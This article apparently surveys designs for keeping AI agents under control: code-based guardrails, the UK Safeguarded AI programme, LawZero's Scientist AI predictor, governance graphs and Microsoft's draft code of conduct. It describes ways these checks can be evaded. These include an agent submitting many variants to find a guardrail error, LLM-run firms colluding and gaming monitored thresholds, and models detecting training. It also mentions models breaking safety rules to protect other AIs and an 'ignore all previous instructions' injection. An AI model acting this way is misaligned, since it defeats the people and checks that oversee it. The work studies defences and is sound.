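A company that lets an AI agent handle refunds or medical records can use a much simpler safeguard. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied *symbolic guardrails*, which are ordinary code that checks each action before the agent carries it out. For example, before the agent cancels a ticket, the code confirms that the ticket belongs to the customer asking. The code always gives the same answer for the same customer and ticket, whereas a guardrail that relies on a second AI's judgement may not.

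The researchers first examined 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of AI agents to see whether any had rules precise enough for code to enforce. In 49 of them, the agent received no safety rules, and in another 19 it received only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only seven had rules that somebody could verify. In five of those seven, the rules covered all of the agent's work, but each of these agents had a narrow job, such as airline customer service. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had verifiable rules covering all of the agent's work.

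Hong and colleagues considered inferring the missing rules from the benchmarks' expected answers, but those answers conflicted. One benchmark contains two nearly identical questions about whether a sales lead counts as qualified. To be marked correct on both, an agent must refuse one as a breach of privacy and answer the other, so no single rule fits both.

They then sorted the rules of three benchmarks by whether code could enforce them. The medical benchmark had no safety rules of its own, so they had an AI write some, partly from an automated analysis of what could go wrong. Finally, they ran agents on the tasks with and without guardrails, with the rules in the agents' instructions both times.

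| Agent's job | Rules that code can enforce | Model | Runs that broke such a rule without guardrails | Task success, without → with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% → 48% |
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% → 70% |
| In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% → 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% → 67% |

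Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%. Simple checks, such as comparing two names or requiring the user to press a button, were enough for 88 of them. The other five needed the software to track the order of the agent's actions or where its information had come from.

With the guardrails on, no run broke an enforceable rule. This was guaranteed, because the code that counts violations when the guardrails are off blocks them when they are on. Task success also went up every time, which is more informative because people often assume that guardrails hinder agents. However, the airline gains could easily be chance. The medical gain is also less clear, because in a third arrangement without guardrails, where the agent wrote its own database requests instead of using ready-made tools, it succeeded 64% of the time, and the difference from 67% was not statistically significant.

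Hong and colleagues suggest that the guardrails help because a blocked agent receives an error message naming the rule it was about to break, and can then try something else. This would also explain part of the contrast with the learned predictive guardrails that Zhao and colleagues tested, which often reduced how much work agents finished. A precise rule also rarely blocks a harmless action.

The guardrails helped most under attack. When simulated users tried to talk the medical agent into breaking a rule, it did so in 62% of runs without guardrails, even though the rule was in its instructions. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4o. But a low average failure rate would not do much to help a hospital that leaked its patient database even once.

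The 74% figure counts a rule about a lost booking the same as a rule about a fatal dose, so it doesn't measure the share of danger that guardrails remove. The researchers also never built guardrails for ten of the medical rules counted as enforceable, because they lacked the necessary medical knowledge, such as the right units for each drug. Code could not enforce some other rules, including ones against making up facts and one against offering compensation unless the customer "explicitly" asks for it. The airline could rewrite the compensation rule so that the agent can pay only after the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can check this easily, but the check would reject nearly everyone who asks in a normal sentence.

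None of these guardrails contains a world model. They compare an agent's request with database records, so they can stop it from cancelling a flight that has already landed but cannot check whether cancelling a future flight will leave somebody stranded.

### The Safeguarded AI programme changes direction

The UK's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to put AI in control of physical systems. When davidad launched it in 2024, he wanted to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

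The programme had three strands. The first would build tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. The second would give a single non-profit organisation £18 million to develop specialised AI that could use those tools. In the third, teams would apply the results in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

In November 2025 ARIA, the agency behind the programme, cancelled the specialised AI and moved the £18 million to the tools. It had already funded teams to write full proposals, and applications were about to close. In an interview with ARIA, davidad said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the abilities he had planned to pay for, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. When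 he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?"

Ammann's team then dropped the planned second phase, which would have deployed AI in real cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical processes. That phase was meant to show companies a safer way to offer powerful AI than an open-ended chat service. But by then, companies were already making AI with dangerous uses openly available, so the demonstration would have come too late to influence that choice. First-phase projects could run to their planned end, and a few might get extensions.

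Ammann, who took over from davidad as director, published the new plan in May 2026. It makes cybersecurity the first application and keeps the tools, for which Ammann's programme had funded 22 projects on theory alone. Davidad's favourite example was a formally verified firewall. Power grids and air traffic control used to send their signals through dedicated wires but now often use the internet, where AI is enabling more people to carry out skilled attacks. Verified software had already resisted attackers in HACMS, whose director, Kathleen Fisher, went on to run ARIA. Researchers also get results much faster from software than from a power station, which matters because the programme ends in 2027. A call for funding that closed in July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

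Results from the physical projects are modest so far. SAILS, the one ARIA features most prominently, deals with the supply of medicines. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 people in that business, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses for AI. They are now working with companies to build and test systems. This is sensible preparation, but it has not yet produced an AI that runs a supply chain under a proved limit on the risk.

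The programme cancelled its specialised AI because general models were becoming good at the same work, so the change of direction does not mean the idea failed. Better general models also make proofs easier to produce. Cancelling the deployments was a greater loss, because they could have shown whether experts and AI together can model a real grid or factory accurately enough to support a guarantee. Proofs about software cannot show this.

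### Is guaranteed safe AI vaporware?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds has called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware", the software industry's word for a product announced but never delivered. Defenders such as Ammann answer that many narrow applications could be significant together.

In 2024, the 20 person-years spent on seL4 were a strong reason to doubt that proofs could ever keep up with the amount of software in the world. The newer results make that argument much weaker. They also make Davidad's hypothesis that checking would become practical in time look more plausible, at least for ordinary programs, but none of the new proofs covers a large neural network that controls something.

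The criticism is still right on the main point. Dalrymple and colleagues promised quantitative guarantees about an AI's effects on the world. The verified libraries, the Signal program and the airline guardrails are useful, but none of them gives a quantitative bound on harm to people.

Ammann's thesis distinguishes *scale* from *scope*. Scale is how close verified work gets to real use, from toy examples to software that people maintain and attack. Scope is the range of things that people can model and verify, from simple programs to physical processes and systems that learn. Progress in 2026 has been almost entirely in scale. Most of the formal models that Djaffal and colleagues had AI draft did not match the researchers' own, even for simple games. The AI had its reasoning switched off, which may have weakened its results, but real systems such as a water supply are also much more complex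 than games.

The gap exists because an AI that writes proofs has an automatic checker, while an AI that models a city's pipes does not. With a proof checker, an AI can find out within minutes whether it has succeeded, and it can try again thousands of times without anyone's help. An omission from the pipe model goes unnoticed until a chemist reads the model or somebody tests the water. Davidad expects AI companies to use the programme's tools as training material because of the quick feedback, and because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests.

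## A predictor without goals of its own

The designs described so far restrict an agent's actions but leave its goals alone. Scientist AI instead limits agency by removing the goals, while keeping as much intelligence as possible. It also gives a probability of harm rather than the proof that guaranteed safe AI would ideally give, so it can cover subjects that nobody knows how to formalise, such as how a conversation affects a lonely person. LawZero, a non-profit that AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is developing it.

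### Predicting an agent without being one

A detective can predict where a burglar will strike next without wanting to steal anything. Prediction becomes dangerous when the predictor also has a stake in what happens. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who wants to forecast the result correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game.

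*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system meant to forecast what agents will do, including their lies and schemes, without choosing forecasts for the effects those forecasts would have. The system, called the Predictor, takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. The paper calls the Predictor disinterested because its training gives it no stake in the outcome.

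Lu and Bengio trace the unwanted goals of current models to two sources. The first is that models learn to imitate human writing and may pick up human drives from it. They suggest this could explain why some models break safety rules to protect other AIs, even though doing so doesn't help with the user's task. The second is that developers then train the models on people's approval, which rewards an answer for its effect on the reader. Scientist AI addresses the first source by changing the data and the second by changing the training.

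### Recording who said what

The Predictor's training data would contain two kinds of record. *Factual statements* are direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems. Nearly everything else is a *communication act*, which records that somebody said something, with the source and date. For example, a record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would be true even though the claim itself is false.

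Whether the claim itself is true becomes a *latent variable*, meaning something that nobody has observed directly and that the Predictor has to infer. Suppose a company announces that its new drug works, and the Predictor had given the drug a 10% chance. A company with a working drug would certainly announce it, but so would 80% of companies with a useless one. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability is

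$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.8} \approx 0.12.$$

The announcement hardly changes the probability that the drug works. If a trial measured a result that 90% of working drugs and 5% of useless ones would produce, that probability would rise from 10% to 67%. The probability after taking account of all the data is called the *Bayesian posterior*, and the probability before it is the *prior*.

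Whenever a record says that someone claimed $x$, training must include "$x$ is true" among the possible explanations. This trains the Predictor on factual questions even in fields where almost all the data consists of people's claims. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to do well as explanations because one fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can account for reports by many authors in many languages. They present this as an assumption that needs testing. The assumption looks safest in chemistry and least safe for popular myths, where people mostly repeat one another and the Predictor would have to infer that copying explains the agreement.

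Bengio and colleagues list what the process for sorting the training data must achieve, but neither they nor anyone else has specified how to do it. If developers used an existing language model to sort a large part of the internet, its mistakes about what counts as a measurement would enter the training data.

### Answers that agree with one another

Training minimises a score that equals zero only if every answer matches the posterior. Calculating the posterior exactly is infeasible for a model of the whole world, so the Predictor can only approximate it. It can answer directly or with an *Explainer*, which proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate and average over.

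Suppose the question is whether a town will flood tomorrow. The Explainer proposes "there will be heavy rain", to which the Predictor gives a 30% chance. It puts the chance of a flood at 20% with heavy rain and 1% without, so

$$P(\text{flood}) = 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.01 = 0.067.$$

If the Predictor's direct answer was 2%, the two answers conflict, and training penalises such conflicts. They matter at a gate with a limit of 5%, for example, because the decision would depend on how somebody asked the question.

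Current language models receive no training of this kind. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether they still obey the rule used in the flood example. It cites earlier findings that their probabilities break simpler rules, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to 1, and that "A and B" should never be more likely than A alone. Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor from scratch, because their argument requires it to have learned only from the sorted data. However, they suggest that experiments on a converted language model could provide early evidence.

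### Keeping consequences out of training

Under its central rule, *consequence invariance*, training must not reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The Predictor can still learn to forecast those consequences, and developers can add any that occur to the data for a new training run, as ordinary observations. But a company that released two versions and kept the one that performed better in use would break the rule, even if it never rewarded either.

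Rewarding accuracy alone isn't enough to keep a Predictor from steering events, as an example from Bengio and colleagues shows, here with a target of 5. A counter moves one step left or right each turn, and its chance of moving right equals whatever probability the Predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every announcement in this range is therefore correct. A Predictor could steer the counter to 5 without ever making an inaccurate forecast, by announcing 75% whenever the counter is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above.

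The formal definition excludes this by swapping futures that the prior treats as equally likely. In the example, left and right are interchangeable, so the announced chance of moving right from 3 must equal the announced chance of moving left from −3. A Predictor that steers towards 5 fails this test because it announces a 75% chance of "right" in both places. One that steers towards zero passes, because swapping left and right leaves zero unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the property is difficult to test from the outside. They require it of the training process, since an untrained Predictor will almost certainly violate it by making lopsided errors.

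### One query through the guardrail

A disinterested Predictor would answer a poisoner's questions as well as a doctor's. The design therefore surrounds it with a *Scaffold*, ordinary code that releases or withholds its answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether steps X, Y and Z will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor gives a probability of 55%.

Before releasing this number, the Scaffold asks the Predictor how likely a harm chosen by the designers is if the user receives the answer, and how likely it is if the user receives nothing. LawZero puts the first figure at 30%. Suppose the second is 1%. The guardrail compares them in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

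$$\ln\frac{0.30}{0.70} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 3.7.$$

If the threshold is 0.1, which lets the odds of harm rise by about a tenth, the Scaffold withholds the 55% figure and returns a symbol meaning "no prediction". For the question about rain in Montreal, the two harm estimates would be nearly equal, so the user would get the answer. Adding "ignore all previous instructions" to the query should have little effect, because the Predictor would treat the phrase as a record that somebody wrote it. LawZero says this resistance needs more study.

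Log-odds make the guardrail very sensitive to rare harms. With a threshold of 0.1, it blocks an answer that raises the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to two in a million but allows one that raises it from 50% to 52%, even though the second adds far more expected harm. Small increases can also accumulate. If a hundred answers each raise the log-odds by just under 0.1 and the effects add up, the odds grow about 22,000-fold, and a one-in-a-million chance becomes about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate limit on the whole sequence of answers. They suggest dividing a risk budget among the answers but leave the details to future work.

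The guardrail also depends on the assumption that withholding an answer is safe. That is reasonable for a request for a toxin recipe, but a hospital may need an answer quickly. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a different threshold and, where the system acts, a conservative fallback, similar to the backup controller behind a verified gate.

Designers describe the harm in ordinary language, as in Level 2 of Dalrymple and colleagues' eight levels, so they can mention manipulation without defining it mathematically. To protect against a misreading, the posterior is meant to cover several readings at once, so that a plausible reading that implies danger raises the estimated harm.

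### An earlier and more cautious bound

This estimate is an average over many theories of the world. If a theory with a 1% posterior probability gives an action a 90% chance of killing somebody, and all the others give it no chance, the average is only 0.9%. In an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and co-workers looked for a bound on the harm under the true theory, without knowing which theory that is.

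Let $w_0$ be the prior probability of the true theory and $w_t$ its probability after $t$ observations. Misleading evidence can make $w_t$ fall for a while. But if the true theory generates the data, $1/w_t$ does not rise on average, and it follows that

$$P(w_t \le \delta\, w_0 \text{ for some } t) \le \delta.$$

If the true theory starts at 1% and $\delta$ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that its probability never drops to 0.05%. A guardrail can therefore calculate the harm under every theory $\tau$ that is still above this level and use the worst result:

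$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{\tau:\, w_t(\tau) > \delta w_0} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau).$$

In the example, the bound is 90%, and the guardrail blocks the action. The observations need not be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

The bound holds only if the true theory is on the list and someone knows a lower limit on its prior. It can also be very restrictive, since one alarming theory can rule out something useful even if its probability is tiny. The researchers tested such guardrails in a small simulation of a slot machine that "explodes" if a payout is too high. The simulation had few enough theories for a computer to check them all. For a model of the world, finding the most alarming theory that is still plausible would be a hard search problem.

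### Could training produce a dangerous Predictor by accident?

The 2026 guardrail depends on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that consistently underestimated harm would let its own dangerous answers through. The 2026 paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, defined as one that, even with its guardrail, raises the log-odds of the chosen harm by more than a fixed amount compared with never answering.

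A single bad answer is rarely enough to let an AI escape human control or ruin the mental health of a hundred people. To cause harms like these, the Predictor would have to make many wrong safety judgements that all contribute to the same harm.

Dangerous Predictors should be rare among randomly initialised networks. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training score, so that Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training.

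Training moves Predictors towards better scores and could also change the share of dangerous ones within a band. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which it raises that share. Every trained Predictor falls into some band, and in each band the dangerous share is at most $C \times R$. Therefore

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

If one in a trillion Predictors were dangerous at the start and training raised that share at most a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a billion. Consequence invariance is the reason to expect a small $C$, since no training signal points towards the dangerous Predictors. They could become more common only if they happened to share some other feature that training favours.

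The theorem itself takes a few lines of algebra, so nearly everything depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are small. Nobody can calculate either for a real system. To give a sense of scale, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot and has to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made them all would be

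$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, which would be a poor assumption here because a single false belief, such as that cutting off your friends does you no harm, could produce all 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors in the band held that belief, $R$ would be at least 1%. According to an appendix to the paper, the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors coincide with the most common ways of being wrong.

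Experiments could at least refute the claim. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar scores. Finding many would show that $R$ is not small, but finding none would prove little. Bengio and colleagues offer a fallback result for readers who doubt that $C$ is small. As computation increases, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, so if a guardrail based on the exact posterior would be safe, one based on the Predictor eventually becomes safe too. The result doesn't establish how much computation this requires.

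The network may also contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Getting it to reveal that knowledge is known as the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. The Explainer helps because it has to put the intermediate claims into words, and training penalises claims whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. Bengio and colleagues call this a partial solution, since some of the knowledge may never appear in words.

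Even a small $C \times R$ would cover only one kind of failure. The theorem defines danger in terms of the posterior, so if the data contain no sign that a substance is toxic, a perfect Predictor will approve it and still count as safe. An omission from a formal world model creates the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues also exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, people who misuse correct answers, hostile queries, deliberately rigged data and several Predictors that interact. The remaining failure is an AI working against its users in a coordinated way. Much of the concern about advanced AI is about this, so a well-supported limit on it would still be valuable.

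### Predictions that bring about what they predict

A published forecast can change the event it predicts, whatever the forecaster wants. Suppose people ask the Scaffold how likely a bank is to fail. If it publishes 2%, depositors stay calm, and if it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their money, so either forecast would be accurate once published.

The Predictor deals with this by treating the release of an answer as an action with effects of its own. It can estimate the chance of failure given that the Scaffold publishes a particular number $q$. A forecast is self-consistent if

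$$q = P(\text{failure} \mid \text{the Scaffold publishes } q).$$

Here 2% and 90% both qualify. In other cases, no number qualifies. Suppose a bank has a 60% chance of failing, unless a forecast above 50% prompts a government rescue that cuts the chance to 5%. Publishing 60% makes the true chance 5%, and publishing 5% leaves it at 60%. The Scaffold can then only look for the number with the smallest error, which is 50%.

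*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this puts the choice between several consistent forecasts in the Scaffold, while the Predictor's own target stays unique. Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to choose by explicit, auditable criteria, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. This answers the worry about hidden goals well, because training never gives the Predictor an incentive to favour one forecast over another. But choosing between 2% and 90% amounts to deciding whether the bank survives, and the people who write the criteria make that decision. For an election forecast, they might find it much harder to agree on which outcome is harmful.

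### Is a predictor with a scaffold an agent again?

Anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent with a short program. The program lists possible actions, uses the predictor to find which is most likely to achieve some goal, carries out that action and repeats the process. Bengio and colleagues concede that the whole system may then be an agent even though the Predictor is not. They reply that its goal is written in code that people can read and audit, whereas a conventional agent's goals are hidden in its learned weights. This is an advantage, at least when the code is short and its owner is honest.

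The theorem does not extend to the agent. It relies on coordinated harmful errors being unlikely to arise inside the Predictor, but an outside agent can produce that coordination by searching for errors that already exist. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000. If the agent submits 10,000 dangerous variants and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. This can happen even if none of the errors reflects a goal of the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built on the Predictor to future work.

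This matters because LawZero intends to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail for other AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), it will evaluate the actions of systems such as Claude and Gemini and block any that are too risky. Some of these systems are very good at searching for ways around obstacles, which is a reason to add independent checks, as Lu and Bengio do. Another reason not to rely on a predictor alone is that the learned guardrails Zhao and colleagues tested sometimes made agents no safer. However, those predictors were ordinary language models without any of the training proposed here.

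### Would developers use it?

Even if the design works, companies may prefer agents, which can run experiments, use tools and learn from the results. Bengio and colleagues reply briefly that the Scaffold can search databases, run simulations and call other software on the Predictor's behalf, provided the results enter only as information for the current question. If the system learns which tools to call, success must mean a more accurate answer, not a preferred effect on the world. They also argue, but have not tested, that the Predictor should in principle be able to match a language model trained with the same data and computing power, because sorting the data adds information without removing any.

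The reply shows that a useful system of this kind is possible, but not that anyone would choose it. Companies improve their products by watching what happens to users, and consequence invariance forbids improving the Predictor this way. A company under competitive pressure could take a finished Predictor, train it a little on customer feedback and sell a better product that no longer meets the conditions of the safety argument. Selling the Predictor as a guardrail avoids some of this competition, since customers can keep the agents they already use.

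Public money may also make commercial demand less important at first. LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will also pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada. Nvidia had donated computing resources in July for training and evaluating the core components.

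The case for Scientist AI is still theoretical, and the 2026 paper contains no experiments. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The experiments on LawZero's research page study existing language models. In one, researchers disturbed the models' internal activity on one sentence, and models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify which sentence it was, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances was dropout, which developers use during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained.

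A first prototype could settle some of the open questions at little expense. Bengio and colleagues propose asking it about the same statement as a fact and as a claim, in different wordings and languages. Its answers should differ between the fact and the claim but agree across wordings and languages. If it gave "the drug works" the same probability as "the company says the drug works", it would have failed to separate facts from claims, and the arguments for its honesty and safety both depend on that separation.

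## Who sets the rules and who can stop the system

People have to choose some of the numbers in a gate, whether it requires a proof or relies on a predictor's estimate. No proof can show that the power grid operator's limit of one overload in a million days is right, or that a remote village should accept more blackouts so that the city has fewer. A proof also cannot determine who may change the limit next year or who may switch the controller off.

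### Bargaining and voting in the open agency plan

In davidad's draft of the open agency architecture, AI services first help the stakeholders' representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. Elicitors then help the representatives state their wishes in the world model's terms. A program called a bargaining solver calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy and selects one that is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Several policies can meet this condition, and the draft does not specify how to choose among them. A standard candidate is John Nash's rule, which multiplies everyone's gains over what they would have without a deal and picks the policy with the highest product.

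Suppose a city, a farming district and a fishing village want an AI to manage the river they share. Policy A stores more water for the summer, and policy B leaves more in the river for the fish. The stakeholders rate their gains over the present arrangement as follows.

| Policy | City | Farms | Village | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 2 | 22 | 200 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 216 |

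A would win a majority vote between the two policies and has the larger total gain, but B wins under Nash's rule. Davidad also lets the solver choose at random, using a public source of random numbers that anyone can verify. A fair coin toss between A and B gives expected gains of 8, 8 and 4. Their product is 256, the highest any mixture of A and B can reach.

This outcome is easy to manipulate. If the village falsely claims that A is worth nothing to it, the best mixture chooses A only one time in six, and the village's true expected gain rises from 4 to about 5.3. The city can also manipulate the outcome with a threat. If it can make the village 2 points worse off whenever talks fail, the village's gain from either option rises by 2, and the best mixture chooses A five times in six. A town downstream that has no representative is left out of the calculation. The resource baseline that davidad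 wants in the specification would only partly protect its people.

The representatives then receive reports on the chosen policy and on what would happen without it, and decide whether to deploy it. The draft suggests a weighted majority vote, or another procedure that a weighted majority prefers. Somebody has to settle the weights before the first vote. Weights based on population might let the city decide alone, while equal weights would let the city and the farms outvote the village.

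The specification will also need changes later. Davidad proposes a version-control system for preferences, partly because people have to restate their preferences whenever the world model changes. Suppose the village asked for a minimum number of fish, and the modellers later separate salmon from eels. Under the old request, the eels could still die out as long as there were enough salmon. A record of these changes helps people notice them, but people still have to agree on who may approve them.

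Similar conflicts arise over the power to halt the system. If any one stakeholder can stop the AI, the village can threaten the city's water supply. If all three have to agree, the city can keep a harmful policy running. One compromise would let any of them switch to the backup controller but require a majority to change the rules. This works only if all three can accept the backup and none likes it so much that they switch to it whenever they can.

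### Preferences, portable proofs and stewardship

The Safeguarded AI programme treats these problems as research questions. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann asks how the people affected by a specification can make informed and legitimate choices about risk, including when information about their preferences is incomplete. This is difficult because people can gain by lying, as the village did in the river example.

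A regulator has to know that a proof matches the system in use, but the company may want to keep the design secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but Ammann says they need further work before they suit problems of this kind and size.

On stewardship, Ammann asks whether institutions can absorb the technology without people losing the channels they now use to keep those institutions roughly in line with their interests. Ammann's programme has funded six teams to work on the social side. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick is applying social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, to preferences about safety. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation is working on specifications drawn from public deliberation.

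### Penalties outside the agent

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling groups of AI agents as a state controls companies, with public rules and penalties. It distinguishes a norm, which sets out what an agent must do, from a rule, which also sets a penalty for not doing it. Training and prompts supply only norms, and an agent may override a norm when it benefits from doing so.

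A *governance graph* sets out the consequences of breaking the rules. It lists the statuses an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the permitted moves between them. A public file called the manifest lists the forbidden conduct and the penalties. One program, the Oracle, searches public records for violations, and another, the Controller, imposes the penalties.

Misconduct stops paying when the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. If $G$ is the extra profit from misconduct, $p$ the chance that it leads to a penalty and $S$ the size of that penalty, the condition is

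$$pS \ge G.$$

If two companies can each earn an extra $300 by colluding and the chance of a penalty is 25%, the penalty for each has to be at least $1,200 to cancel out the expected gain. This works without anyone knowing whether the agents have good values, as long as they care about profit.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, tested this in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. Such firms can learn to divide the market without communicating, with each taking one good. The researchers compared three arrangements: no rules, a ban on collusion in the firms' prompts, and the governance graph. They ran each arrangement 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in pairs,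 and scored collusion from 0 to 4.

| Arrangement | Average score | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The governance graph reduced the average score for every model and pair, but the threat of a penalty was rarely enough by itself. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, almost five per run. The fines ranged from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, with a $200 minimum.

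The result is also less general than it appears from the table. The researchers had tuned the penalties in earlier trials of the same market, and the Oracle monitored some of the measures that determined the collusion score. Firms could therefore have learned to keep those measures low while harming customers in other ways. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game the fixed thresholds.

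The framework is weaker for more dangerous systems because it assumes that designers know what the agent wants. A fine won't deter an agent that doesn't care about money, and no later penalty can undo a catastrophe. Suspension, by contrast, takes away the agent's ability to act, whatever its goals. The framework seems best suited to small, frequent, reversible harms such as overcharging, while irreversible actions still need a gate that blocks them in advance.

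### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that these models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. The code therefore ranks human control above completing a task. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "a warning shot".

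Microsoft's 37-page draft code of conduct for AI models is intended for models developed from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The company invited public comments for six weeks, including on how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state, and planned to train its models on the code afterwards. The draft fits the preference Microsoft AI expressed earlier, in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, for fairly specialised AI "within limits" over an unbounded and highly autonomous system.

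Training a model to accept shutdown creates only a soft limit because it depends on the model, whereas a power switch that the model cannot reach is a hard limit. Training can still be valuable, because the gate has fewer attempts to block when the model rarely tries to break the rules. In the market experiment, the written ban that failed was only in the prompt, and nobody had trained the models to follow it, so its failure doesn't show that Microsoft's method will fail.

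Microsoft's code also leaves much of the authority with Microsoft. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), Suleyman promised to stop developing any system that might "run away from us". Microsoft itself would have to judge when a system had reached that point, while its competitors kept developing theirs. A public consultation can improve a code, but it doesn't let the public vote on it or halt a model.

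### Reviewers who cannot understand what they approve

A commenter on davidad's draft objected that people are bad at judging formal statements of even a few hundred lines. The commenter asked why, if people must use informal judgement to decide whether a specification is good, they shouldn't use it to judge the AI's plans directly.

Davidad replied that informal judgements are inconsistent and that people find plans even harder to judge than outcomes. In his view, laws have done much to reduce harm by clearly defining what is definitely bad, and a specification could do the same. He hoped that the best formal descriptions would be surprisingly short. He also cited Google, where he said at least three people had reviewed each of several billion lines of code. AI assistants could help reviewers, but he warned that reading an assistant's explanation does not replace understanding the specification,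 because such explanations are often untrue.

The Google example shows that an organisation can review an enormous amount of formal text. But Google can run its code and fix faults when users complain, whereas a specification meant to prevent a rare catastrophe may go untested until the catastrophe happens. Ammann therefore wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The fishing village could then reject a future with no eels without having to read formal logic. Such tools seem the most promising answer to the objection, although reviewers who all use the same tool may all miss the same problem.

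### Captured regulators

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The risk is high for advanced AI because regulators may depend on developers for expertise and even for proof-checking tools. A captured regulator could make a valid proof easier to find without falsifying anything, for example by raising the permitted daily chance of a blackout from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

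Public specifications make this harder to hide. Pierucci and colleagues note that regulators can inspect a manifest without seeing a company's proprietary agents. Journalists and rival companies can do the same if the manifest is published. In the market experiment, each manifest had a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Entries could be added to the penalty log but not changed or removed. Outsiders can also rerun a proof check if they have the certificate, the world model and the specification.

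These safeguards work well against forged proofs and secret changes to the rules, but much less well against a bad rule that a regulator adopts openly. They also don't reveal an omission from the official world model, because every independent checker starts from that model. Somebody has to challenge the rule or the model, and a court, a legislature or the voters must be able to force a change. Publication has drawbacks too, since agents can learn to stay just below a published threshold. Some specifications, such as a detailed list of dangerous DNA sequences, are also unsafe to publish.

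### Perfect obedience and concentrated power

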